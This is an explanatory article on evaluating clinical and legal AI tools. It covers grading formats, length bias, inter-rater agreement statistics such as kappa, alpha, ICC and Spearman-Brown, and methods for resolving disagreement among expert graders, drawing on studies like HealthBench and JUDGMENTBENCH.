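- **Length.** OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 35.9 points when its answer was the longer of the two and by 17.2 when it was the shorter. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and did badly overall, but roughly broke even when its answer was longer.
- **Familiarity.** OpenEvidence led by 33.8 points among physicians who had an account with it and by 22.6 among those who did not.

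Length and familiarity therefore seem to have affected the size of OpenEvidence's lead but not its direction. The NYU referee had suggested making the answers similar in length or format, but the team declined, arguing that these are part of what a doctor gets from each product. That is reasonable for finding the more useful product, but it makes it harder to learn which one is more often right.

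The scoring format can reverse a verdict even when the graders' opinions of the answers stay the same. Suppose a physician scores two tools on ten questions:

| | Seven questions | Three questions | Average score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 4 each | 1 each | 3.1 | 7 |
| Tool B | 3 each | 4 each | 3.3 | 3 |

Tool A wins most of the comparisons, where a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, but Tool B has the better average because Tool A fails badly on three questions.

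There is some evidence against this explanation. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" ratings as wins, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points but remained statistically significant. If OpenEvidence had mostly been winning narrowly and losing badly, the lead should have disappeared.

Nobody can separate the effects of the remaining differences with these data, because the Real-POCQi study had more graders, matched their specialties to the questions and also used comparisons. But Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, and the NYU scoring guide is public, so another team could recruit new specialists to score the Real-POCQi answers one at a time on the NYU scale. If OpenEvidence still came first, the scoring format probably didn't cause the reversal.

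NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' test of harmful advice, used a third format, with rubrics that rated the harm of possible actions. Palmer reports that the four clinical tools tested through programming interfaces made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The NYU physicians found no significant difference in harmful content between systems, but with 100 queries they could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points. The NOHARM results are therefore a reason to doubt that the NYU ranking holds for safety, though they don't contradict the physicians' scores for clarity or completeness.

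### The dispute over interests

OpenEvidence alleges that the NYU authors had an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company claimed on X that the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. It wrote to the journal asking for a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests in line with institutional and journal policies, but declined to comment further.

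The company has not proved the allegation in public. The NYU team submitted the study on 1 December 2025, but without the date of the alleged request, we can't tell which came first. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski writes that he can't judge the company's claims about private events. He did check its claim that the team added the real clinical queries only after peer review, and the record confirms it.

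OpenEvidence also quoted the review as saying that the results "lack[ed] epistemic grounding". But the referee had said this criticism would apply only if the team failed to address contamination, and the team tried to address it with the new queries. Kucharski adds that OpenEvidence had earlier publicised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. TechTarget reported that the company kept using such benchmarks to promote its Darwin model after the dispute.

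Feng and colleagues disclose that OpenEvidence ran and paid for the survey in the second study and helped plan the data collection. The blinded analysis helps protect the calculations from bias, but it can't correct a bias in which questions entered the pool or which physicians answered the emails. Outsiders can check the published answers for errors, but they can't see the questions that the company's filters removed.

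Companies also gain influence by controlling access to their tools. The NYU team typed in every query for the clinical tools because it had no programming interface, while OpenEvidence provided one for Feng's study. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer the company would grant access case by case, and only if it could be "very vocal" about how researchers should run their tests.

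Wolters Kluwer raised a different objection to the NYU study, that it lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The Real-POCQi study also lacked one. Both studies relied on physicians' opinions of the answers rather than an independent answer key.

### Rubrics against comparisons

A direct comparison of two grading formats needs one group of experts to use both on the same tasks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *JUDGMENTBENCH* with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included revising an indemnity clause and drafting questions for a client interview.

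The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. For each task, a lawyer used one of two methods:

- With the **rubric**, the lawyer scored all three documents against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. The criteria gave points for substance, structure and style and deducted them for faults such as invented facts.
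- With **comparative judgement**, the lawyer saw the same three levels in pairs and chose the better document each time.

The lawyers alternated between methods from task to task. Yang and colleagues then pooled the judgements for each task and used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether each method put the three levels in the intended order. With three levels, the correlation is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. It averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring one document with a rubric.

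The advantage is much smaller for single judgements. Lawyers chose the document from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. The correlation is so high because it pools the judgements of about 17 lawyers for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. An auditor who wants a verdict on a single answer, and has only one or two graders for it, should expect accuracy closer to the single-judgement figures.

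Length accounts for much of the remaining advantage. The document from the higher level was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker document with a longer version in 300 comparisons, left the excellent one unchanged, and asked 12 of the lawyers to compare them again. Preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to separate length from everything else. Call the advantage from length L and the advantage from other qualities Q, both in percentage points:

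- Excellent document longer: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- Excellent document shorter: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. With lengths balanced, lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time. That isn't far above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the samples differ and length may have raised the rubric scores too.

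The model assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker document changed nothing else that mattered. Yang and colleagues also point out that a longer legal analysis may really be better because it covers more exceptions.

The "intended order" is open to question because the quality levels came from prompts that asked a language model for different degrees of six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. An experienced lawyer found the differences realistic, but when the team asked GPT-5.4 to choose between excellent and good documents, it preferred the excellent one only 69 times out of 100. Real documents also tend to be strong in some respects and weak in others, whereas these prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together.

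Factual accuracy was not one of the six criteria, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method helps lawyers catch a false statement or a misused case, the main concern of an accuracy audit. A rubric that explicitly covers such errors might be better for catching them. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics may have measured the wrong things, and a different set might have recovered the order better.

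The result also does not show that the NYU team chose the wrong format. Its physicians gave each answer four broad scores, while the lawyers used a separate list of criteria for each task. Feng and colleagues defend comparisons by arguing that rubrics are less accurate in expert fields. *JUDGMENTBENCH* gives that view some support, but it also shows how easily an answer's length can influence a comparison.

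### Choosing a format for an audit

Comparisons don't measure error rates, so a tool that physicians prefer to its rival 70% of the time might make a serious error in 1% of its answers or in 40%. A hospital might buy the tool if the rate is 1%, but should reject both tools if it is 40%. A preference also doesn't show how the tool compares with a rival that wasn't in the test, or what the developer needs to fix.

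In one sitting, graders can choose the better of two answers and then mark any false statement or dangerous omission in each. The auditor can use the choices to rank the tools and the marks to estimate how often each tool fails. An answer that graders prefer despite marking a serious error is worth reviewing, because they may be rewarding its style. Grading this way takes longer than the median Real-POCQi comparison, which lasted about two minutes, so the auditor may have to use fewer questions.

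The auditor should set the format and criteria before seeing any results. The NYU team designed its physician test after general models had won on two benchmarks, and OpenEvidence approached Feng's group after losing on all three NYU tests. Neither fact shows that anyone chose a design to get a particular answer, but publishing the protocol beforehand would have made that easier to rule out. The protocol should also include some pairs of answers in which the more accurate one is shorter, so that the auditor can measure how much length influences the graders.

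## How to measure agreement between graders

The NYU Langone physicians usually scored an answer within one point of each other, but their Krippendorff's alpha was low. An auditor who published only one of these findings could make the panel look excellent or very poor, depending on which one they chose.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement is the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It is high whenever nearly all the answers deserve the same verdict, and also when the graders are too lenient to fail anything. Two people who each passed 90% of the answers at random would still agree about 82% of the time.

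Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two graders sort the same answers into categories, such as pass and fail:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when graders agree less often than that.

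Suppose two graders mark 100 answers and agree on 90 of them:

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only one passes | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each grader passes 90 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Each grader passes 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the two graders would both give a pass by chance 0.9 × 0.9 of the time and both give a fail 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, so they would agree by chance 0.82 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the second row, they would agree by chance half the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

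The two kappas differ because the graders agreed on different shares of the failures. When each grader passed 90 answers and failed ten, they agreed on only five of the failures. If the failed answers were dangerous, the second grader passed half of the dangerous answers that the first had failed. When each grader passed 50 answers and failed 50, they agreed on 45 of the failures.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five AI models' answers to 200 exam-style questions. The physicians agreed 89.1% of the time about Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that was usually wrong, and 82.9% of the time about the larger Gemma 3 27B. This six-point gap disappears when agreement is corrected for chance using kappa. Averaged over all pairs of physicians, kappa was 0.618 for the small model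 and 0.656 for the large one, which is too close to rank them.

Some researchers think a lopsided pass rate lowers kappa too much, so they use versions that assume chance would spread the verdicts evenly over the categories, regardless of how often the graders used each one. For pass-or-fail verdicts, one version, PABAK, is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is 0.80 in both rows of the table, so a reader who saw only PABAK would not know that the graders in the first row had disagreed about half the failures. An auditor who prefers PABAK should report agreement on the failures separately.

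Kappa is undefined when the graders pass everything. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI system that writes case reports about rare diseases, gives an exact agreement of 1.00 between clinicians and an AI grader on whether the reports passed a check for hallucinations. Both gave a pass all 30 times, so the agreement expected by chance is also 1 and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. A program that automatically passed every report would have matched the clinicians equally well.

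Papers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". The statisticians Landis and Koch published this scale in 1977 and described it as arbitrary. Whether 0.61 is good enough for an audit depends on how many answers each grader marks alone and how much harm a wrong pass could do.

### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa requires two graders who have both judged every answer, and its basic form treats all disagreements alike. Many audits have more than two graders, missing grades, or scores instead of categories.

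Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, even if some skipped answers. For the two rows of the table above, it gives 0.45 and 0.80, almost the same as kappa.

Alpha can also give large disagreements more weight than small ones, if the auditor specifies how far apart the verdicts are. When Philipp and colleagues asked the physicians how difficult each question was, they coded easy as 0, medium as 1 and hard as 2, then squared the differences. A disagreement between easy and hard therefore counted four times as much as one between easy and medium. Alpha for difficulty was only 0.208, compared with an average of 0.598 for correctness. An auditor who wants to report separate results for easy and hard questions should therefore be wary of letting one physician sort them.

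The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a benchmark on medical ethics, uses a common version called ICC(2,1), which amounts to:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)

The variance between graders arises because some are more generous than others. The remaining variance arises because they differ about particular answers.

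Suppose one grader scores three answers 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and another scores them 4, 7 and 10. The variance between answers is 9, the variance between the graders' averages of 5 and 7 is 2, and there is no residual variance. The ICC is therefore 9/(9 + 2), or 0.82. ICC(3,1), which ignores differences in how generous the graders are, is 1.

The more forgiving version is good enough for ranking systems if every grader scores every system, but not for reporting how many answers scored at least 7, because the first grader would count one and the second would count two.

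Like kappa, the ICC falls when the answers hardly differ. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports that pairs of graders agreed 83% to 100% of the time on whether follow-up advice was appropriate, yet the ICC was 0.33. Nearly every consultation passed several of the safety checks, so scores on those checks hardly varied. When that happens, the ICC can't show whether the graders would recognise bad advice, because they saw so little of it.

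| Measure | When it applies | What the auditor should state |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders sort every answer into categories | How many answers each grader passed |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders use ordered categories, such as poor, fair and good | How much more a wide disagreement counts than a narrow one |
| Krippendorff's alpha | More than two graders, or gaps in the grading, on any type of scale | How far apart any two verdicts are |
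| ICC | Graders give numerical scores | Whether generosity counts as disagreement, and whether the figure is for one grader or an average |

### One grader or the panel's average

An average of several graders' scores is more reliable than one grader's score, because their individual errors partly cancel out, as the lawyers' did in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from r, the reliability of one grader, and k, the number of graders:

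reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Reliability of one grader | Average of 2 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Graders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 11 |
| 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 |

The formula assumes that the graders are interchangeable and make their errors independently.

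It is easy to use the wrong value for r, the reliability of a single grader. In *MedHELM*, a collection of medical benchmarks (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), 20 clinicians scored AI models' answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity on 56 tasks, which involved writing clinical notes and answering patients' questions. At least two clinicians scored each answer, and the clinicians' ICC was 0.43. If that is the reliability of one clinician, a panel of five would reach 5 × 0.43 / (1 + 4 × 0.43), or 0.79, and a panel of six would reach 0.82, enough for a target of 0.80.

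The methods section of *MedHELM* defines its ICC of 0.43 as the reliability of two clinicians' average. The reliability of one clinician is therefore 0.43 / (2 − 0.43), or about 0.27, and a panel needs 11 clinicians to reach 0.80. The 95% confidence interval for the ICC runs from 0.295 to 0.585, so the panel could need anywhere from 6 to 20 clinicians.

Bedi and colleagues also rescaled each clinician's scores to remove differences in how generously they graded, so agreement on the original scores was probably lower still. The *Nature Medicine* version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), describes the 0.43 in its results as "the average agreement between clinicians themselves", which many readers would take to be a figure for single clinicians.

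Some studies report the reliability of a single grader's scores, and it can be just as low. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts who audited add-on skills for medical research agents had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.300. By the Spearman-Brown formula, scores from ten such experts would have to be averaged to reach 0.80.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the intraclass correlation (ICC) both for a single expert and for the average of the panel. Fifteen counselling experts rated 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which one AI model counselled another that played the client. On four of the five scales, including empathy and overall quality, the ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single expert and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the average. A reader who saw only the ICC for the average would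 think that the experts largely agreed.

Even the higher figures are too high for the scores in that study, because the formula gives them for an average of 15 experts' ratings and each session had only eight to ten. With nine ratings, the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their averages do not directly estimate the reliability of the scores they used.

The fifth scale measured how well the counsellor responded when the client argued against changing. A single expert's ICC was 0.03, and a panel would need well over 100 such experts to reach 0.80. The experts found the simulated clients compliant, so counsellors had little resistance to respond to. More realistic clients would probably improve agreement on this scale more than additional experts would.

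Many papers report reliability only for the graders' average score. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had five senior specialists score diagnostic reports by 16 AI models and 60 physicians. They describe the scoring as highly reliable, with ICCs of 0.748 to 0.940 on the nine dimensions. They correctly label these ICCs as applying to the average of the five specialists' scores, but the corresponding range for one specialist is about 0.37 to 0.76.

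The mix of reports probably also raised agreement. One of the weaker models gave 42 of the 60 patients the same traditional diagnosis, and experts can easily agree that such a model is bad. On the choice of ingredients, the ICC was 0.908 for the AI models' reports but 0.667 for the physicians' reports. That 0.667 is equivalent to about 0.29 for a single specialist.

An auditor needs the figure for the average when the verdict is based on that average, as it was for Xie and colleagues. The figure for one grader is needed when each answer gets only one grader, or when a hospital plans to have a single doctor check the system's output. Readers can work out either figure from the other if the paper also gives the number of graders.

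The NYU physicians' low alpha is a bigger problem for identifying which individual answers were unsafe than for ranking the systems, since each system's average came from 300 gradings.

### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

An auditor who finds low agreement needs to know whether to replace the graders, rewrite the criteria or change the questions. HealthBench has unusually large data on this. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether an AI model's response met one criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 combinations of response and criterion, or cases, nearly all of which had exactly two graders.

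The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would agree by chance on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). They actually agreed on 77.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. This is low, but higher than the 0.28 that Borgohain and Mariathas cite for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression.

They then divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts:

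- 2.4% was due to the physician, meaning that some physicians were generally stricter than others.
- 15.8% was due to the criterion, since responses met some criteria more often than others.
- 81.8% was left over at the level of the individual case.

The small share for physicians means that hardly any of the variation in this dataset comes from habitually harsh or lenient graders. Seven physicians had unusual pass rates, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

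The remaining 81.8% of the variation combines real differences between the responses with disagreement between physicians, in unknown proportions. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as disagreement about particular cases, but their calculation has no separate term for whether a response met the criterion. Suppose every pair of physicians agreed perfectly, and three-quarters of the responses met each criterion. Neither the physician nor the criterion would explain any of the variation in verdicts, so all of it would be left over even though nobody had disagreed.

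Their analysis of the disputes is more useful. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Disagreement was 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medical evidence was unclear, but 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Physicians apparently agree fairly well on how an answer should deal with unsettled medicine, but less well on how it should respond when a patient hasn't mentioned their age or other medicines.

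An auditor can respond by adding the missing facts to the question, or by stating in the rubric whether a good answer should ask for them. Changing the rubric is often better, because real patients leave things out and adding the facts makes the test less realistic. Neither step would remove most of the disagreement, because the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

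Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they graded within their own specialty, but the test was weak. The dataset doesn't give the physicians' specialties, so the researchers inferred each one from the subjects of the cases that the physician had graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell in the assigned specialty. Many physicians were therefore probably in the wrong group, which could have hidden even a substantial effect.

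No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves, though it could be often. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline condition, and repeated the diagnosis only 53% of the time. An audit could measure this by repeating some cases, as in a screening test.

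### How the task affects agreement

The ten physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues agreed with one another much more than HealthBench's physicians did. Kappa averaged 0.612 across the 45 pairs of physicians, and raw agreement averaged 84.1%. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine, kappa rose to 0.709, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one physician's.

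The task was easier to agree on. The questions came from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Each had one short gap to fill, and the physicians could see the reference answer while grading. They could also abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Kappa leaves out abstentions, so it covers only the answers that both physicians felt able to judge. If graders in an audit had to judge every answer, their agreement might well be lower.

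Longer answers are harder to grade because they can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether grading one sentence at a time helps. They hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third of them written by physicians and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer, both as a whole and sentence by sentence.

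| | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of scoring the sentences. When physicians judged single sentences, they agreed more about correctness but much less about relevance. This is probably because a grader can check one factual claim on its own but needs the rest of the answer to tell whether a sentence is relevant. Agreement about risks was low either way, perhaps because the graders had to think of warnings the answer should have included.

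These figures are Randolph's kappa, which, like PABAK, assumes that chance spreads the verdicts evenly, so they can't be compared with the German study's 0.61. They may also make the sentence-by-sentence method look more reliable than it is. The sentences' average correctness scores were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. If that means the physicians passed about 97% of the answers, they would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance alone. On a pass-or-fail scale, a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 also corresponds to 94% agreement. Cohen's kappa could then be close to zero, and the apparent improvement would mostly reflect how rarely anyone found a fault. Bologna and colleagues have released their ratings, so another team could check.

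Judging individual sentences took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues found that judging three sentences per answer instead of six gave similar results and took about as long as judging the whole answer. This is risky in an accuracy audit because graders may skip the one dangerous sentence.

### What agreement cannot show

All these measures compare graders with one another, not with the truth. If ten physicians learned the same dose and a new guideline has since halved it, they will all pass an answer that gives the old dose, and kappa will count this as agreement. If the auditor adds graders with the same training, the Spearman-Brown formula will predict a more reliable average, but the shared error will not shrink.

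The study by Bologna and colleagues may be an example. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graders judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged single sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders marked the whole answers down because they were shorter than the AI models' answers. The short answers may instead have left out something important, which a grader looking at one sentence wouldn't notice. At least one of the two methods gave a misleading score, although the graders agreed fairly well under both.

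A grader can also be consistent but still far from other experts' judgement. Kiuchi and colleagues had four AI models score each counselling session three times. Each model's repeated scores for overall quality (ICCs of 0.51 to 0.82) agreed more closely than one expert's scores did with another's. But the models' scores were 1.2 to 1.9 points above the experts' average on a five-point scale. The models often rewarded a respectful tone and quick planning in sessions that the experts considered emotionally shallow.

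In the German study, all ten physicians saw the same reference answer, so if it was wrong, it could have misled all of them in the same way. Some of their agreement may come from the reference answer rather than their own knowledge. An auditor can find out how much by having a few specialists grade a sample without the reference answers. If their verdicts differ from those of the graders who saw them, someone should check the reference answers against current sources before trusting either group.

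## What to do when qualified experts disagree

When two qualified graders disagree about an answer, the auditor needs to know why before choosing how to settle it. One grader may have made a careless mistake, which a second look usually corrects. The question may have left out information, leading the graders to make different assumptions, and adding that information can resolve the disagreement. Or the graders may hold different professional views, which neither a second look nor a fuller question will settle.

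### Slips, gaps and differences of view

Some of the best data on slips come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US standards agency NIST tests search systems. In its 2009 Legal Track, teams searched emails from the energy company Enron for documents that a company would have to hand over in a mock lawsuit. Law students, lawyers and professional reviewers judged a sample of 49,285 documents. The teams could appeal these judgments to a senior lawyer, who sided with them on 89% of the 2,976 documents they contested.

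Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, examined a sample of the overturned judgements. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right about nearly 90% of the documents and clearly wrong about roughly 5%, with only about 5% open to argument. They had expected mostly borderline documents. For example, a reviewer had rejected an email whose author planned to be "shredding 'till 11am", although the request covered the destruction of documents. The sample contained only successful appeals, where slips are most likely to turn up. Cormack's university had also entered the evaluation, so its team may have filed some of the appeals.

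Missing information causes a different kind of disagreement, which Borgohain and Mariathas found among HealthBench's physicians. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. Two researchers judged which passages answered a search for types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, in cerebral palsy, and their agreement was barely better than chance. One imagined the searcher as a patient's brother or sister worrying about the future. The other rejected almost every passage because they imagined someone who knew the medical terms and wanted only the link between the two conditions.

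Lawyers can also reasonably disagree about a complete text. In another Enron email, an employee asked whether to send original guarantees to the contracts department or to a vault. The request covered documents about the "retention" of documents as well as their destruction. One lawyer could argue that storing a guarantee means retaining it, and another that the email is only about where to file it. Grossman and Cormack considered either reading defensible.

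In history, Christopher Browning and Daniel Goldhagen both studied a German police battalion that shot Jews in occupied Poland, and both relied heavily on the same post-war interrogations. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) stressed conformity and group pressure. Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) attributed the killings to a hatred of Jews that he thought most Germans shared. They disagreed partly about which testimony to trust. Goldhagen disregarded the policemen's excuses unless other evidence supported them, while Browning thought a careful historian could use some of them. Many historians rejected Goldhagen's wider thesis, but they still differ over how much to trust self-serving testimony. A grader who favours one explanation could mark down an answer that gives only the other.

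### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from four AI models: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each reply. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, the likelihood of harm, and how clearly the reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system ("boundaries").

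The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 on boundaries to 0.295 on active listening, and was 0.204 on correctness.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the paper's figures show about as much disagreement over psychosis. Scores lay on average 0.602 points from their mean for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference between suicide and attention deficit was statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

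In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach:

- Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it could not.
- Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again.
- Psychiatrist C wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

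Few replies did that, and C gave 92% of them a 2 for boundaries. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4, so an average of 3 would match neither psychiatrist's opinion.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have helped, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible approach. That seems too pessimistic about boundaries. The rubric could have specified whether a reply must disclose that it came from an AI, and all three psychiatrists could then have checked for it. They might still have disagreed about whether to require that disclosure, but the auditor could have decided that openly before grading started.

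The evidence about C is also ambiguous. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but it interprets C's very high scores on the two harm factors to mean that C saw the most danger. If 5 was the best score, C considered the replies safer than the other two did.

Because only one psychiatrist represented each approach, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the approach and how much from the person. No psychiatrist scored a reply twice, so some of the disagreement may reflect inconsistency in each person's own scoring. All three had trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues reasonably call their result an existence proof. It shows that qualified experts can disagree this much, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how often this happens.

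### Voting, discussion and a third opinion

The simplest remedy is a majority vote. Pooling grades this way helps when each grader is right more often than not and the graders make their mistakes independently, as it did with the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. But if a common misconception leaves each of five graders with a 40% chance of being right on a question, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, and adding graders lowers that percentage further.

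A majority vote also hides how close it was. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses bone marrow samples, where pathologists classify cells differently often enough to change some diagnoses. If the answer key comes from a majority vote, a score of 94% measures agreement with the prevailing opinion, and readers can't see how many answers were contested. Voting also can't settle a disagreement between only two graders, which often occurred in HealthBench.

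Discussion works well when a disagreement comes from a slip, since a grader who has overlooked a warning will usually accept the point once a colleague shows them the sentence. Teams extracting data for systematic reviews often settle their differences this way. But graders may also change their verdicts without being persuaded by evidence. A junior doctor may give way to a professor, or the group may drift towards whoever talks most. The auditor should record every verdict before the discussion and note the reason for each change. If a grader switches without giving a reason, the resulting agreement gives the auditor no information about the answer.

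An auditor can also send split verdicts to a third expert. If this adjudicator is no better than the two graders and judges independently, the final verdicts will be the same as in a three-way majority vote. The auditor saves money, because the adjudicator sees only the splits, but gains no accuracy. To do better than a vote, the adjudicator needs something the graders lacked, such as a narrower specialty or time to research the question. Even then, the adjudicator won't catch errors on which the two graders agreed. When experts hold different views, as psychiatrists A and C do, the adjudicator's ruling only adds a third opinion.

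### Estimating each grader's errors

A vote counts a careless grader as much as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each grader's error rates without an answer key. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it works as a loop:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally true.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with these provisional ones, to estimate how often that grader passes wrong answers and fails right ones.
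3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to graders who seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the loop's final estimates are that 70% of all answers are right, and that a careful grader passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while each of two lenient graders passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The careful grader fails an answer that both lenient graders pass, so a majority vote would pass it. The probability of those three verdicts is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.04, if the answer is right, and 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.32, if it is wrong. Given that 70% of all answers are right, this one has about a 23% chance of being right.

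*A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes STAPLE, a method that combines several experts' outlines of a lesion and weights each expert by estimated error rates. *STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates graders' error patterns in AI evaluations and identifies answers whose verdicts remain uncertain, which an auditor could send to a specialist.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every answer has one correct verdict, that each grader's error rates stay the same from answer to answer, and that graders err independently. A cardiologist who is reliable on heart failure but weak on drug interactions breaks the second assumption. The independence assumption matters more. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) points out that if all the graders but one are inaccurate, the accurate one will look like the outlier.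 If two graders remember an old dose and the third has read the new guideline, the model may therefore rate the third as less reliable. An auditor can reduce this risk by including answers whose correct verdict is already known.

The method also handles differences of view poorly. C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries, so C's scores would add little information and the model would give them little weight. The auditor would then unintentionally side against C.

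### Anonymous rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree with senior colleagues. In an audit, each grader would first give a verdict and a reason in private. A facilitator would send everyone a summary of the verdicts and reasons, without names, and the graders would judge the answer again. They would stop after a fixed number of rounds, or once agreement reached a level the auditor had set in advance.

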